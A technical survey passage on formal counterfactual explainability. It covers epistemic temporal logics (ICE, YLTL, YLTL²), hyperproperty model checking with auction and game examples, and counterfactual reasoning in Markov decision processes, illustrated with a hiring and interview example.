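In the variant where nobody can obtain the accounting qualifications, ICE fails whenever the recruiter wants an accountant. For such cases, General Counterfactual Explainability allows α and β to describe the recruiter as well. An applicant in IT might then know that she would have received an offer if the recruiter had wanted someone like her for IT.

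She always knows this, because she can see her own field and gender, and a recruiter who wanted exactly those would have made her an offer. The general requirement therefore holds even when the company hides its preference, so it can't be used to distinguish companies that reveal their preferences from those that don't.

Finkbeiner and Siber's test for unnecessary parts can help here, but we have to adjust it. The test accepts α ∧ β only if neither part might have been enough alone. If we put it into ICE unchanged, the requirement fails in round 0 of t even when the applicant sees the preference, because applying in sales would have been enough and so no pair passes. The requirement must therefore also accept single attributes that the applicant knows might have been enough.

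With this adjustment, the general requirement distinguishes the two systems again. A woman who has applied in IT and cannot see the recruiter's preference knows that a recruiter who wanted a woman for IT would have made her an offer. But she does not know whether both the gender and the field had to be different, because the field alone would be enough if the recruiter wanted a woman for sales, and the gender alone if the recruiter wanted a man for IT. She also cannot know that any other antecedent is sufficient and has no unnecessary part. If the recruiter wanted a man for accounting, changing a single attribute is not enough, and if the recruiter wanted a man for IT, any pair that is enough contains an attribute that is enough alone.

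External Counterfactual Explainability changes who has to know. It requires the recruiter to know, after every rejection, which attributes of the applicant might have led to an offer according to the recruiter's own similarity ordering. The recruiter can satisfy this without even seeing the application, because recruiters know what they want. (Finkbeiner and colleagues, in their paper on the Dutch auction, define a different requirement with a similar name, External Causal Explainability, in which the affected agent knows how the outcome depended on other agents' actions.)

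Here are the verdicts for three versions of the hiring system, with the plain subset ordering for both agents:

| Requirement | Preference shown | Preference hidden | Preference shown, nobody can apply in accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (ICE) | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Weak, as printed | violated | violated | violated |
| Weak, repaired | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| General | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
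| General, without unnecessary parts | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| External | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

In the middle column, the external requirement holds and ICE does not, so somebody other than the applicant has the explanation. The company could fix this by telling the applicant what the recruiter knows. In the last column, both fail because no choice by the applicant would have helped when the recruiter wanted an accountant.

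### Knowing only that IT was wrong

ICE gave the right verdicts on the first two systems partly because their applicants have two attributes. Suppose instead that the recruiter selects only by field and keeps the preferred field secret. A person who applies in IT and gets no offer knows that the recruiter wanted either accounting or sales. The antecedent "she had not applied in IT" has two closest traces, one where she applies in accounting and one in sales. She gets an offer in exactly one of them, whichever field the recruiter wanted.

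| "If she had not applied in IT, there … have been an offer" | Recruiter wanted accounting | Recruiter wanted sales | Does she know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| would (Lewis) | true | true | yes |
| would (Universal Would) | false | false | no |
| might (Lewis) | false | false | no |
| might (Existential Might) | true | true | yes |

With Existential Might, the applicant therefore knows that not applying in IT might have brought an offer, and the same holds for accounting and sales. The system satisfies ICE, although she does not know which field she should have chosen. If there were 20 fields instead of three, she would still know this explanation, but it would be almost worthless.

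Universal Would blocks this explanation because "not in IT" does not lead to an offer on both closest traces. The only antecedents that do are those that amount to naming the right field, and she does not know which field that is. But we cannot simply replace "might" with "would" in ICE. The pairs include impossible ones, such as "in sales and in IT", for which "would" is vacuously true, so every system would satisfy the requirement. It is therefore necessary to ask for both operators inside the knowledge operator:

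K_a(((α ∧ β) □→ offer) ∧ ((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

We could instead keep "might" and remove the negated attributes from Att(a). This also works in the example, because each remaining attribute names one field, but it depends on which propositions the modeller has chosen. A proposition "office job" that covered both accounting and sales would bring back the same uninformative explanation, even without any negation.

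The choice of operator also affects how much a company has to disclose. In the full hiring system with a hidden preference, ICE with Existential Might holds if the company tells each rejected applicant whether her field, her gender or both failed to match. For example, a woman in IT who hears that both failed to match knows that she might have had an offer as a man in a different field. The stronger formula also requires her to know whether the field was accounting or sales. The weaker requirement may be acceptable if the company has good reasons to keep the field secret, but the choice should be deliberate.

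### Knowing which actions were causes

In *Knowing Why*, Khan and Lespérance (2021) ask whether an agent knows the causes of an effect instead of whether she knows a counterfactual. They use the situation calculus, a logic in which the present state depends on the initial state and the actions since then. An action is a cause if it made the effect true and no later action undid the effect. Earlier actions are also causes if they made that action possible or enabled it to have this effect.

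In their example, a robot holds block 1 and performs five actions, after which block 1 is broken. Dropping a block breaks it only if it is fragile, and quenching it (cooling it rapidly) makes it fragile. The robot does not know whether block 1 was fragile at the start.

| Step | Action | A cause if block 1 was not fragile at the start | A cause if it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | drop block 1 | yes | yes |
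| 1 | quench block 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | quench block 2 | no | no |
| 3 | pick up block 1 | yes | no |
| 4 | drop block 1 | yes | no |

If block 1 was fragile from the start, the first drop broke it. If not, the first drop still counts as a cause because it emptied the robot's gripper, which let the robot pick the block up and drop it again. The robot knows whatever is the same in both columns, namely that step 0 was a cause and step 2 was not. It does not know whether the other three steps were causes.

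If the robot knows that a block was fragile at the start if and only if it is glass, it can learn all the causes by checking whether block 1 is glass. Khan and Lespérance prove more generally that sensing whether a fact holds reveals all the causes if they are the same in every possibility that agrees with the actual one on that fact. An agent also retains what it knows about causes for as long as it continues to know that the effect holds.

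Both accounts define knowledge as truth in all the possibilities an agent cannot rule out, but they differ in what the agent has to know. Suppose that trying to pick up a block one already holds does nothing. The robot knows that step 0 was a cause, although keeping hold of block 1 at that step alone would not have saved the block, because the robot would still have broken it at step 4, after quenching it. The robot also knows, without checking for glass, that the block would be intact if the robot had never dropped it. An agent can thus know a counterfactual explanation of the kind that ICE requires without knowing most of the causes.

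Khan and Lespérance's robot learns the causes after the effect has occurred, while ICE demands an explanation in the same round as the rejection. YLTL can also express a delay. Suppose the company publishes each round's preference one round later. ICE fails, but this requirement holds:

G(¬offer → X ⋁ K_a Y((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

It means that one round after each rejection, there is a pair of attributes that the applicant knows might have brought an offer in the previous round.

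In Khan and Lespérance's account, agents see every action, so they can be ignorant only of the initial state and what follows from it. This doesn't fit an applicant who cannot see the recruiter's choice. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains*, by Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, comes closer to her case because its agents know what they did but not how the environment reacted.

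The example is a robot that moves through locations 1, 2 and 3 in turn. It knows that either location 1 or location 2 is risky, and that entering a risky location may or may not make it vulnerable to attack. In fact, location 2 is risky, and the robot becomes vulnerable when it enters.

| What the robot has checked | What it knows about the causes of its vulnerability |
|---|---|
| nothing | the move to location 3 was not a cause; it is not even sure that it is vulnerable |
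| that it is vulnerable | the move to location 1 was a cause, either directly or because it led to location 2 |
| that it is vulnerable and location 2 is risky | the moves to locations 1 and 2 were both causes |

At the start, the robot knows that it is not vulnerable, but it loses this knowledge as it moves. An agent in YLTL can lose knowledge in the same way. She has perfect recall, so she never forgets what she observed, but a fact she once knew can change without her noticing.

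Knowledge can also be a cause. Khan and Lespérance describe a thief who peeks at a customer's PIN, steals the card and withdraws $500. Since nobody can withdraw money without knowing the PIN, peeking is one of the causes of the thief's having the money. YLTL also allows knowledge in an antecedent, but the result can be misleading. When the company hides the preference, "if the applicant had known in round 0 that the recruiter wanted someone for sales, she would have had an offer" is true on t. It is true because she can find out what the recruiter wants only by getting an offer, so she already has the offer on every trace where she has this knowledge, and not because the knowledge would have helped her choose.

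## Checking explainability and privacy automatically

We could judge the hiring systems by hand because their rounds are independent and they have only 36 states. Larger systems need an algorithm, and it cannot just test one trace at a time.

### Properties of several traces

Suppose a system had only two traces. In the first, t, a woman applies in IT in round 0 and the recruiter wants a woman for sales. The second differs from t only in round 0, where a woman applies in sales and the recruiter wants an accountant. In this system, "if she had applied in sales, she would have had an offer" is false in round 0 of t, although it was true in the full hiring system. The truth value changes because the two systems contain different alternatives to t.

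An LTL formula is true or false on a single trace, regardless of what else the system can do. A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several traces to each other. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) credits the term to Clarkson and Schneider. Many hyperproperties come from computer security. For example, requiring a program's visible outputs to be the same on all its traces ensures that an attacker who sees only those outputs learns nothing about its secret inputs.

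Finkbeiner and Siber describe explainability as an intended flow of information. Privacy requirements forbid a flow of information, so the same methods can check both. ICE requires that a rejected applicant know attributes that might have brought her an offer. Its knowledge operator refers to all the traces she cannot rule out, and its counterfactual refers to alternatives to each of these traces. The similarity ordering compares the alternatives three traces at a time.

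The best-known logic for hyperproperties, HyperLTL, extends LTL with the quantifiers "for every trace" and "there is a trace", which must all come at the front of a formula. ICE must introduce new traces in every round without an offer, so Finkbeiner and Siber translate YLTL into a more flexible logic.

### Translating a formula

The target logic, FO[<,E], comes from *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* (2016). Its variables stand for points, and each point is a position on a particular trace. There are three kinds of basic statement, apart from x = y:

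- p(x): the atomic proposition p is true at point x.
- x < y: the points are on the same trace, and x comes first.
- E(x, y): the points have the same position, possibly on different traces.

The first two are enough for LTL, because an LTL formula is evaluated on a single trace. With the equal-level predicate E, we can also compare round 3 of one trace with round 3 of another.

Take the formula G(a_sales □→ offer), which means that in every round, an applicant would have had an offer if she had applied in sales. (It is false in the hiring system, where the recruiter sometimes wants an accountant.) We write v ≤ₓ u if v's trace is at least as close to x's trace as u's trace is. Read from top to bottom, the right-hand column is the translation:

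| Part of the formula | Translation |
|---|---|
| the system satisfies it | for every point x₀ with no point before it, |
| G | for every point x on the same trace, from x₀ onwards, |
| □→, first quantifier | for every u such that E(u, x) and a_sales(u), |
| □→, second quantifier | there is a v such that E(v, x), a_sales(v) and v ≤ₓ u, and |
| □→, third quantifier | for every w such that E(w, x), w ≤ₓ v and a_sales(w), we have offer(w) |

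The last three rows define Universal Would. Every trace is accessible under the subset ordering, so the translation does not need a separate accessibility condition.

The remaining part, v ≤ₓ u, applies to any three points with the same position, one each on the traces of x, v and u. If the points on the traces of x and v differ on one of the ten tracked propositions, the points on the traces of x and u must differ on it too. The formula uses E to line up the three points and < to keep each on its own trace.

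Finkbeiner and Siber's printed translation leaves out E(w, x) in the last row. Without it, w could be any round of a close trace, so a failed sales application in round 7 could make the conditional false in round 0. Their definition of the operator does not have this problem.

The knowledge operator is simpler. K_a φ becomes "for every point y such that E(y, x), if the agent's observations on the two traces agree up to this position, φ is true at y".

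### What decidability costs

Finkbeiner and Siber conclude that there is an algorithm that decides whether any given finite system satisfies any given YLTL formula. They rely on HyperQPTL, for which a checking algorithm already existed. HyperQPTL extends HyperLTL with QPTL's quantifiers of the form "there is a way of placing q along the trace". *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (2020) shows that HyperQPTL can express everything FO[<,E] can, and more.

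The algorithm turns the quantifier-free part of the formula into an automaton, then removes the quantifiers one by one, from the innermost outward, using the same operations as the construction of the cause automaton. "For every trace" means "there is no trace for which not", so removing a universal quantifier involves complementing the automaton.

Each switch between the two kinds of quantifier requires complementing the automaton, which can make it exponentially larger. If 10 states become 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the next switch can produce 2¹⁰²⁴ states, a number with 309 digits. The worst-case size is therefore a tower of exponentials, which gets taller as counterfactual and knowledge operators are nested more deeply.

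This bound is high, but its tower of exponentials is no worse than for a logic with only time and knowledge. The requirements also nest just one counterfactual inside one knowledge operator. Finkbeiner and Siber leave the exact complexity of YLTL open.

Their 2023 logic was also decidable, but only with counterfactuals at the top level of a formula. It could express "if she had applied in sales in round 3, there would have been an offer in round 3", with three "next" operators in both the antecedent and the consequent. A similar formula works for any other given round, but none covers all the infinitely many rounds. YLTL covers them by putting the counterfactual under "always", but it lacks the counting that QPTL allowed.

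The 2023 paper also proved that an algorithm can decide whether some trace satisfies a formula. The corresponding question for HyperQPTL, whether some set of traces satisfies a formula, is undecidable. The 2023 logic avoids this difficulty because its formulas describe single traces.

### Causes without a list of candidates

ICE lists every pair of attributes an applicant might have had. This doesn't work for the Dutch auction, where the first bidder wins. The auction can stay open for any number of steps, so no finite list covers every set of missed opportunities.

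Finkbeiner and Siber therefore worked with Hadar Frenkel on a second-order version of YLTL, called YLTL², whose quantifiers range over sets of traces. Let o mean that the auction is open and w₁ that Bidder 1 has won. The requirement for Bidder 1 is

G((¬w₁ ∧ ¬o ∧ Y o) → ∃X K₁(X ⇝ ¬w₁))

where X ⇝ ¬w₁ means that X is the temporal cause of her not winning. Whenever the auction has just closed without her winning, there must be a set X that she knows to be the cause. In this internal requirement, X concerns only her own bids, and everybody else's stay fixed. ∃X comes before K₁ for the same reason as the large "or" in ICE.

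However, Beutner and colleagues proved that adding unrestricted quantification over sets of traces to HyperLTL makes checking undecidable. A formula can then express "some set of traces satisfies this HyperQPTL formula", which is the undecidable question from above. Checking remains undecidable even for a finite system, because the quantified set X can contain traces that don't come from the system.

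Each trace in a set can record a snapshot of a computer with unlimited memory. A formula can require the set to contain the starting snapshot, the successor of every snapshot in it, and no snapshot where the computer has halted. Such a set exists if and only if the computer runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every program. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026), in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, cite a proof that the unrestricted problem is even harder, equivalent to deciding which statements about numbers, sets of numbers and sets of sets of numbers are true.

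Requiring X to be unique does not make checking decidable. Beutner and colleagues studied formulas where X is the smallest set with a certain property. They use such sets to define common knowledge, where everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. The relevant set starts with the actual trace and keeps adding traces that some agent cannot distinguish from one already included. This set is unique, but checking formulas with smallest sets of this kind is still undecidable in general. Their tool, HySO, therefore approximates the sets from below and above, and may never reach a verdict.

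Temporal causes are unique too, but they have a simple membership test. An input sequence belongs to the cause if the effect occurs on every system trace that is at least as close to the actual trace as the sequence is. With common knowledge, we may have to follow a chain of any length to find out whether a trace belongs to the set.

Since the actual trace fixes the cause, the algorithm never has to search for X. It only has to check that the cause is the same on every trace that Bidder 1 cannot rule out. Two sets are the same if every sequence is in both or in neither, so ∃X K₁(X ⇝ ¬w₁) becomes:

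Every sequence ρ belongs to the cause either on all the traces she cannot rule out or on none of them.

This quantifies only over individual traces, and the algorithm for HyperQPTL can check it.

The method works only for a fragment of YLTL². Inside the scope of ∃X, a formula may use "and", "next", "before", "always", "historically" and the knowledge operator, but not "or", and the effects must be LTL formulas. The three researchers first claimed that the method worked for the whole logic, and later published a correction with a counterexample. Suppose a and b both occur at step 0, and we ask for one set X that is the cause of "a or b" and also either the cause of a or the cause of b. No such set exists, because the three causes are "a or b occurs", "a occurs" and "b occurs", which are all different. But the translated formula is true, because it allows X to be the cause of a for a sequence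 ρ with only a, and the cause of b for one with only b. All the requirements below are within the fragment.

### Three Dutch auctions

Suppose the auction is open at steps 0, 1 and 2, and Bidder 1 bids at step 2 and loses. If she cannot see the other bids, she has to consider three possibilities:

| First bid by somebody else | Cause of her loss, in terms of her own bids |
|---|---|
| step 0 | she did not bid at step 0 |
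| step 1 | she did not bid at step 0 or step 1 |
| step 2 | the empty set: she tied and lost by chance |

In the last row, the same bids could have won, so nothing she did guaranteed the loss. In this case, YLTL² treats the cause as the empty set, which she can know like any other cause.

Because the causes differ, no single X works in this blind auction. A public auction solves the problem by showing Bidder 1 all the bids, but it violates the privacy requirement that she never know Bidder 2 is bidding (G ¬K₁ b₂).

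The third version broadcasts a signal when the first bid comes in, without naming the bidder. If the signal comes at step 1, Bidder 1 knows that the second row is correct. She does not know whether Bidder 2 or Bidder 3 made the bid, so this auction satisfies both requirements.

The three researchers checked each version with two to five bidders on a laptop. They also checked an external requirement, that Bidder 1 knows how the outcome depended on the other bidders' actions, and a full requirement, that she knows how it depended on everybody's. The times in this table run from the fastest to the slowest of the four sizes:

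| Auction | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | violated (0.85–7.85 s) | violated (0.88–9.45 s) | violated (0.96–10.3 s) | satisfied (0.22–0.27 s) |
| Public | satisfied (0.78–7.24 s) | satisfied (0.87–9.52 s) | satisfied (0.81–10.3 s) | violated (0.30–1.21 s) |
| Signal | satisfied (0.86–8.03 s) | violated (1.02–9.92 s) | violated (1.02–10.4 s) | violated with two bidders, otherwise satisfied (0.24–0.29 s) |

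With only two bidders, if the signal comes when Bidder 1 has not bid, Bidder 1 can infer that Bidder 2 has. With three bidders, Bidders 1 and 3 could make the same inference if they shared what they knew, but the requirement does not account for such sharing.

The signal auction violates the external requirement because later bids can also be part of the external cause. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at steps 1 and 2, and Bidder 1 bids at step 3. Without the bid at step 1, Bidder 2 would still have won with the bid at step 2. The external cause therefore includes both of Bidder 2's bids, but the signal reveals only the first.

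The privacy requirement is also weaker than the researchers' description of it. They say that Bidder 1 never knows whether Bidder 2 bids, but the formula only rules out her knowing that Bidder 2 does bid. As long as the auction is open and there has been no signal, Bidder 1 knows that Bidder 2 has not bid. Some leak of this kind is unavoidable, because to know that her mistake was failing to bid at step 0 or step 1, she has to know that the first rival bid came at step 1, and so that Bidder 2 did not bid at step 0.

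### Rock, paper, scissors and pennies

In the second experiment, two people play rock-paper-scissors, and each sees only their own move and the result. A player who loses with rock can infer that the opponent played paper, so players can explain their losses without any extra signal. The same kind of inference violates a privacy requirement that Player 1 must not know that the opponent played rock unless the game was a draw.

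A popular variant adds a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper.

| Game | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves | satisfied (0.49 s) | satisfied (0.53 s) | satisfied (0.55 s) | violated (0.24 s) |
| With the well | violated (1.02 s) | satisfied (0.93 s) | violated (1.08 s) | satisfied (0.29 s) |

A player who loses with rock now doesn't know whether the opponent played paper or the well. Scissors would have beaten paper, and paper would have beaten the well. The external requirement still holds, because the player knows which moves beat rock.

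The internal verdict shows that YLTL² is much stricter than ICE. The effect in this experiment is losing. Playing paper would have avoided a loss whether the opponent played paper or the well, since paper draws against paper and beats the well. The player therefore knows a counterfactual explanation: "if I had played paper, I would not have lost." But the complete cause is "rock or the well" against paper and "rock or scissors" against the well, and the internal requirement fails because the player does not know which of these it is. This requirement is too strict if the goal is for users to know at least one thing they could have done differently, because it can reject systems that meet that goal.

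In the third experiment, matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and everyone wins if all the coins match. Players see only their own coin and the result. This information is enough to satisfy all three requirements with two players, but none with more. The researchers then added an output that shows a player when theirs was the only coin that did not match, which satisfies the internal requirement for any number of players.

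The privacy requirement here is that after a failed round, Player 1 does not know that Player 2 chose heads. Only the version without the extra output satisfies it, and only with more than two players. In the auction, the designers could find a signal that satisfied both the privacy requirement and the internal requirement, but no signal can do so in matching pennies. If Player 1 chose tails and everybody else chose heads, the internal requirement means she must know that her own choice was the cause. It was the cause only if all the others chose heads, so she also knows that Player 2 chose heads.

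### From games to real systems

The largest game of matching pennies had 12 players and 2¹² = 4,096 transitions. The time to check the explainability requirements grew polynomially with the size of the system, while the time for the privacy requirement hardly changed. Both grew much more slowly than a tower of exponentials because the encoded requirements switch between kinds of quantifier only once.

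Checking is difficult because the system grows exponentially with the number of its parts. In the signal auction, adding a fourth bidder and then a fifth each multiplied the time to check the internal requirement by about 2.4. If this continued, 15 bidders would take roughly half a day. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no variables has over a billion states, so checking real software directly is infeasible. The method can check a small model of who acts when and who sees what, such as the hiring system. Decisions about disclosure often belong in such a model, but somebody has to make sure that the real system behaves like it.

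The prototype translated YLTL² formulas and passed them to AutoHyper, a checker for HyperLTL. *OmegaHyper* (2026), which presents a newer checker, describes AutoHyper as the only complete checker for arbitrary HyperLTL formulas and systems. According to the paper, most published benchmarks have at most one switch between universal and existential quantifiers, but even one requires building a product of several copies of the system and complementing an automaton made from them. Faster checking of such formulas would directly help with checking explainability requirements.

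Other tools, such as HyperQB, consider traces only up to a maximum length. They can handle larger systems and often find violations, but they generally cannot prove that a requirement holds. A company could use one to find a case where a rejected applicant lacks an explanation, but not to show that there are no such cases. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) points out two practical obstacles. These tools require low-level descriptions of the system, and all trace quantifiers must be at the front of the formula. The paper's method accepts much more abstract models.

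If there is no model, we can record runs of the system and check the requirement on them. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that this check is decidable even when the requirement quantifies over sets of traces without restriction. If we store the runs as a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a branch, the memory needed for checking grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. If runs can also share their endings, the record is more compact, but the memory needed can grow exponentially with its size.

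For explanations, however, a record of past runs is a poor substitute for a model. The closest alternative may never have happened, so the closest recorded one may include unnecessary changes. Missing runs also make agents look better informed than they are, because they leave fewer possibilities to rule out. If the only recorded rejections of women in IT came from recruiters who wanted a woman for sales, then, judged by the record alone, every woman rejected in IT would count as knowing that she should have applied in sales.

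## Agents with random outcomes or learned policies

Finkbeiner and Siber said their 2023 logic could be used on the trajectories of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards. But the same action can often have different results in such an agent's environment. To keep these chance outcomes the same in a counterfactual, a modeller would have to track every chance event, but usually nobody has a record of them. Researchers therefore infer what they can about these events from the observed run and give the counterfactual a probability instead of a truth value.

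### A test and an interview

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state.

Suppose an applicant takes a test and, if she passes, has an interview. She can prepare lightly or thoroughly for each.

| Preparation | Chance of passing the test | Chance of an offer after the interview |
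|---|---|---|
| light | 40% | 50% |
| thorough | 70% | 80% |

She prepares lightly for both, passes the test and fails the interview. Would she have got an offer if she had prepared thoroughly for the interview? The 80% in the table is the chance for an applicant about whom we know nothing else. This applicant failed after light preparation, which is evidence about how her interview went.

The MDP does not determine how much this evidence matters. Here are two ways in which 100 interviewees might respond to preparation:

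| At the interview, the applicant would get an offer | Thoroughness never hurts | Thoroughness sometimes hurts |
|---|---|---|
| with either preparation | 50 | 30 |
| only with thorough preparation | 30 | 50 |
| only with light preparation | 0 | 20 |
| with neither | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 50 people get an offer after light preparation and 80 after thorough preparation, as the MDP requires. But of the 50 who fail after light preparation, thorough preparation would have helped 30 in the left column and all 50 in the right one, so the answer is 60% in the left column and 100% in the right.

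No experiment can show which column is correct, because nobody can have the same interview twice. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls this part of a causal model an arbitrary and unfalsifiable choice, whereas experiments can typically test the effects of interventions.

### Keeping the luck fixed

A popular choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced in 2019. Every possible next state s receives the score

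log P(s | current state, action) + G_s

where G_s is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. This reproduces the probabilities of the MDP exactly. To evaluate a counterfactual, we

1. draw many sets of the numbers G_s and keep those that lead to the observed next state,
2. change the action, which changes the probabilities but not the numbers G_s, and
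3. count how often each next state now has the highest score.

After light preparation, an offer and a failure are equally likely, so the applicant failed because G_fail was larger than G_offer. Thorough preparation gives the offer an advantage of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. She would still have failed if G_fail was larger by more than that, which happens in 40% of the draws consistent with her failure, so the probability that she would have received an offer with thorough preparation is 60%.

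The Gumbel-max model has a property called counterfactual stability. A change can replace the observed outcome with another only if it raises the other outcome's probability relative to that of the observed one. Thorough preparation therefore cannot turn a pass into a failure, which rules out the right-hand column.

We can now compute the chance of an offer for two applicants who prepared lightly throughout. One failed the interview. The other failed the test, so her second choice of preparation had no effect.

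| If she had prepared thoroughly for | She failed the interview | She failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| the test only | 0% | 25% |
| the interview only | 60% | 0% |
| both | 60% | 40% |

More preparation for the test would have changed nothing for the applicant who failed the interview, since that applicant would have passed the test anyway. With more preparation, the applicant who failed the test would have passed it with probability (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 50%. She would then have had a 50% or 80% chance of passing the interview.

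### At most k changes

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses the Gumbel-max model and searches for the best expected outcome with at most k changed actions. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and number of changes remaining, it compares repeating the observed action with using one change to take the best other action. The result is a policy, because the best change at a later step can depend on how the earlier changes turned out.

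They applied the algorithm to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were 11 themes that a therapist could choose for a weekly session. Changing up to three actions per patient would have improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, which suggests that most therapists' choices were nearly as good as the alternatives the algorithm could find.

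For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The algorithm mostly changed sessions 10, 13 and 16 and replaced restructuring thoughts with behavioural activation, particularly when the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist found this sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very hard for severely depressed patients. However, the researchers had estimated the MDP from the same small group of patients, and a severity level from 0 to 4 leaves out much of what a therapist knows.

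A method that allows at most k changes picks the run with the best outcome within that limit, even if another run needs fewer changes. With k = 2, it therefore recommends that the applicant who failed the test change both preparations, although changing one would already have made an offer possible. Closest-trace semantics instead ranks runs by their distance from the actual one, so an explanation adds a change only if the antecedent requires it, and the outcome plays no part in the choice of trace. Limiting the number of changes also requires someone to choose k. In simulated problems with a lot of randomness, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the number of different explanations grew rapidly with k, so they recommend keeping it low.

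Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, come closer to Lewis by looking for the smallest number of changed actions, k, with which the expected reward reaches a given threshold. For the applicant who failed the test, one change is enough for a 20% chance of an offer, and two are needed for 30%. This amounts to ranking policies by the number of changed actions, where the antecedent is "the expected reward reaches the threshold". However, if several policies with the same number of changes reach the threshold, the algorithm returns the best one, whereas a "would" conditional has to hold for all of them.

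### When the alternative loses touch with the run

The second applicant's chances at the interview come directly from the MDP, because she never had an interview we could learn from. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this happens often in longer runs. Once the alternative run has moved far enough from the observed one, it can no longer reach any state that was a possible next state in the observed run. Under the Gumbel-max model, the observations then have no influence on it. They also object that a budget of changes favours repeating the observed action in states where it may make no sense.

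They solve this by allowing only alternatives that can come back under the influence of the observed run within a set number of steps. In one test, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid falls into a dangerous square at step 3. With a limit of six steps or fewer, every permitted path leads back to the danger, so no improvement is possible. With a limit of seven, the agent can reach its goal.

Using the MDP's ordinary probabilities is acceptable where the run provides no evidence. But if most steps in an explanation rely on them, the explanation is advice for applicants in general more than an account of what went wrong for this applicant.

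### Covering many causal models at once

The Gumbel-max model is one of many that fit a given MDP. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) therefore computes the lowest and highest probability that any suitable model allows. Without further assumptions, the applicant who failed the interview would have had a 60% to 100% chance of passing with thorough preparation.

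Ranges like this quickly become useless over many steps, so Lally and colleagues assume counterfactual stability and add a second condition, monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot be more likely in the counterfactual case than in the MDP. This narrows the applicant's range to 60–80%.

The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one of the paper's examples, a system moves from state 0 to state 1, though it could have moved to state 2. If it had started in state 1, its chance of moving to state 2 would be 60% under the MDP but 65% under the Gumbel-max model. So "all causal models" here means all those that satisfy both conditions, which in some cases excludes the Gumbel-max model, the most popular one.

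They then choose the policy with the best worst case across this range. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, its average worst-case reward was 1,660, compared with −85 for the policy based on the Gumbel-max model. It also did better in the worst case in the other four environments. Some advantage is expected, since only their policy was designed for the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how much a policy's worst-case reward can depend on an untestable assumption.

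The 2026 paper also allows for errors in the MDP's probabilities, which it estimates from recorded runs. In one run, an agent on a grid walks into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most of the alternative paths, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% of the paths reached it. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed, so someone relying on it might be told that one different decision would have been enough when it would not.

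To check their method, Lally and colleagues average the counterfactual results over many observed runs and compare the average with the true value of the new policy. We can do the same for the applicants. Of those who prepare lightly throughout, 20% get an offer, 20% fail the interview and 60% fail the test. With thorough preparation, their chances would have been 100%, 60% and 40%, so the average is

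0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56

which is the MDP's own figure for thorough preparation, 0.7 × 0.8. In the grid environment, the true value was 333, and the average bounds from 100,000 simulated paths were 228 and 392. This test can expose a faulty calculation, but it cannot identify the right causal model. If thoroughness sometimes hurts at the interview, the first two chances become 60% and 100%, and the average is still 0.56.

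### A temporal logic with probabilities

Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, put such counterfactuals into a temporal logic called PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic). Its main operator is

I_@t . P_≥p(φ)

which means that if we had made the change I at a point t steps before the end of the observed run, φ would have had a probability of at least p. The change is usually a new policy, and φ is a temporal formula with a time limit. "If she had prepared thoroughly from the start, the probability of an offer within two steps would have been at least 50%" is true of the applicant who failed the interview and false of the one who failed the test.

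PCFTL has no similarity ordering, so the user has to specify the change, as with interventions in structural equations. But it can express things that YLTL cannot, such as how much a new policy would have raised the probability of staying safe. It can also cover what happens after the recorded run ends, using newly sampled random outcomes. This matters if two policies both avoid every obstacle during the recording but one leaves the robot in a more dangerous place.

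Kazemi and Paoletti check formulas by sampling, so their results can be wrong with a small probability. They do not check counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. In their main experiment, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid has ten steps to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region, and it sometimes moves in a random direction. Switching from a deliberately poor policy to the best one at the start would have made success much more likely, while switching one step later would have helped less. They also applied the logic to neural-network policies in larger grid worlds.

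### Changing the policy instead of the run

We can also ask how the agent's policy should have been different. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) distinguishes research on minimally changed policies from research on runs with at most k changed actions. Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues take the first approach in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (2025). They look for the closest policy that keeps the probability of a bad outcome below a limit.

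In their example, an impatient client applies for a loan. If the bank asks for a revised application, the client gives up with probability 70%, and the overall probability of rejection is 41.1%. The probability of rejection falls to 20% if the client instead gives up with probability 14% at that point and changes nothing else.

Kobialka and colleagues measure closeness by adding three quantities: the number of states where the policy changes, the average change, and the largest change. Minimising only the largest change would give a different answer, in which the client also becomes more patient at two other points and no probability has to change by more than 0.51, rather than 0.56.

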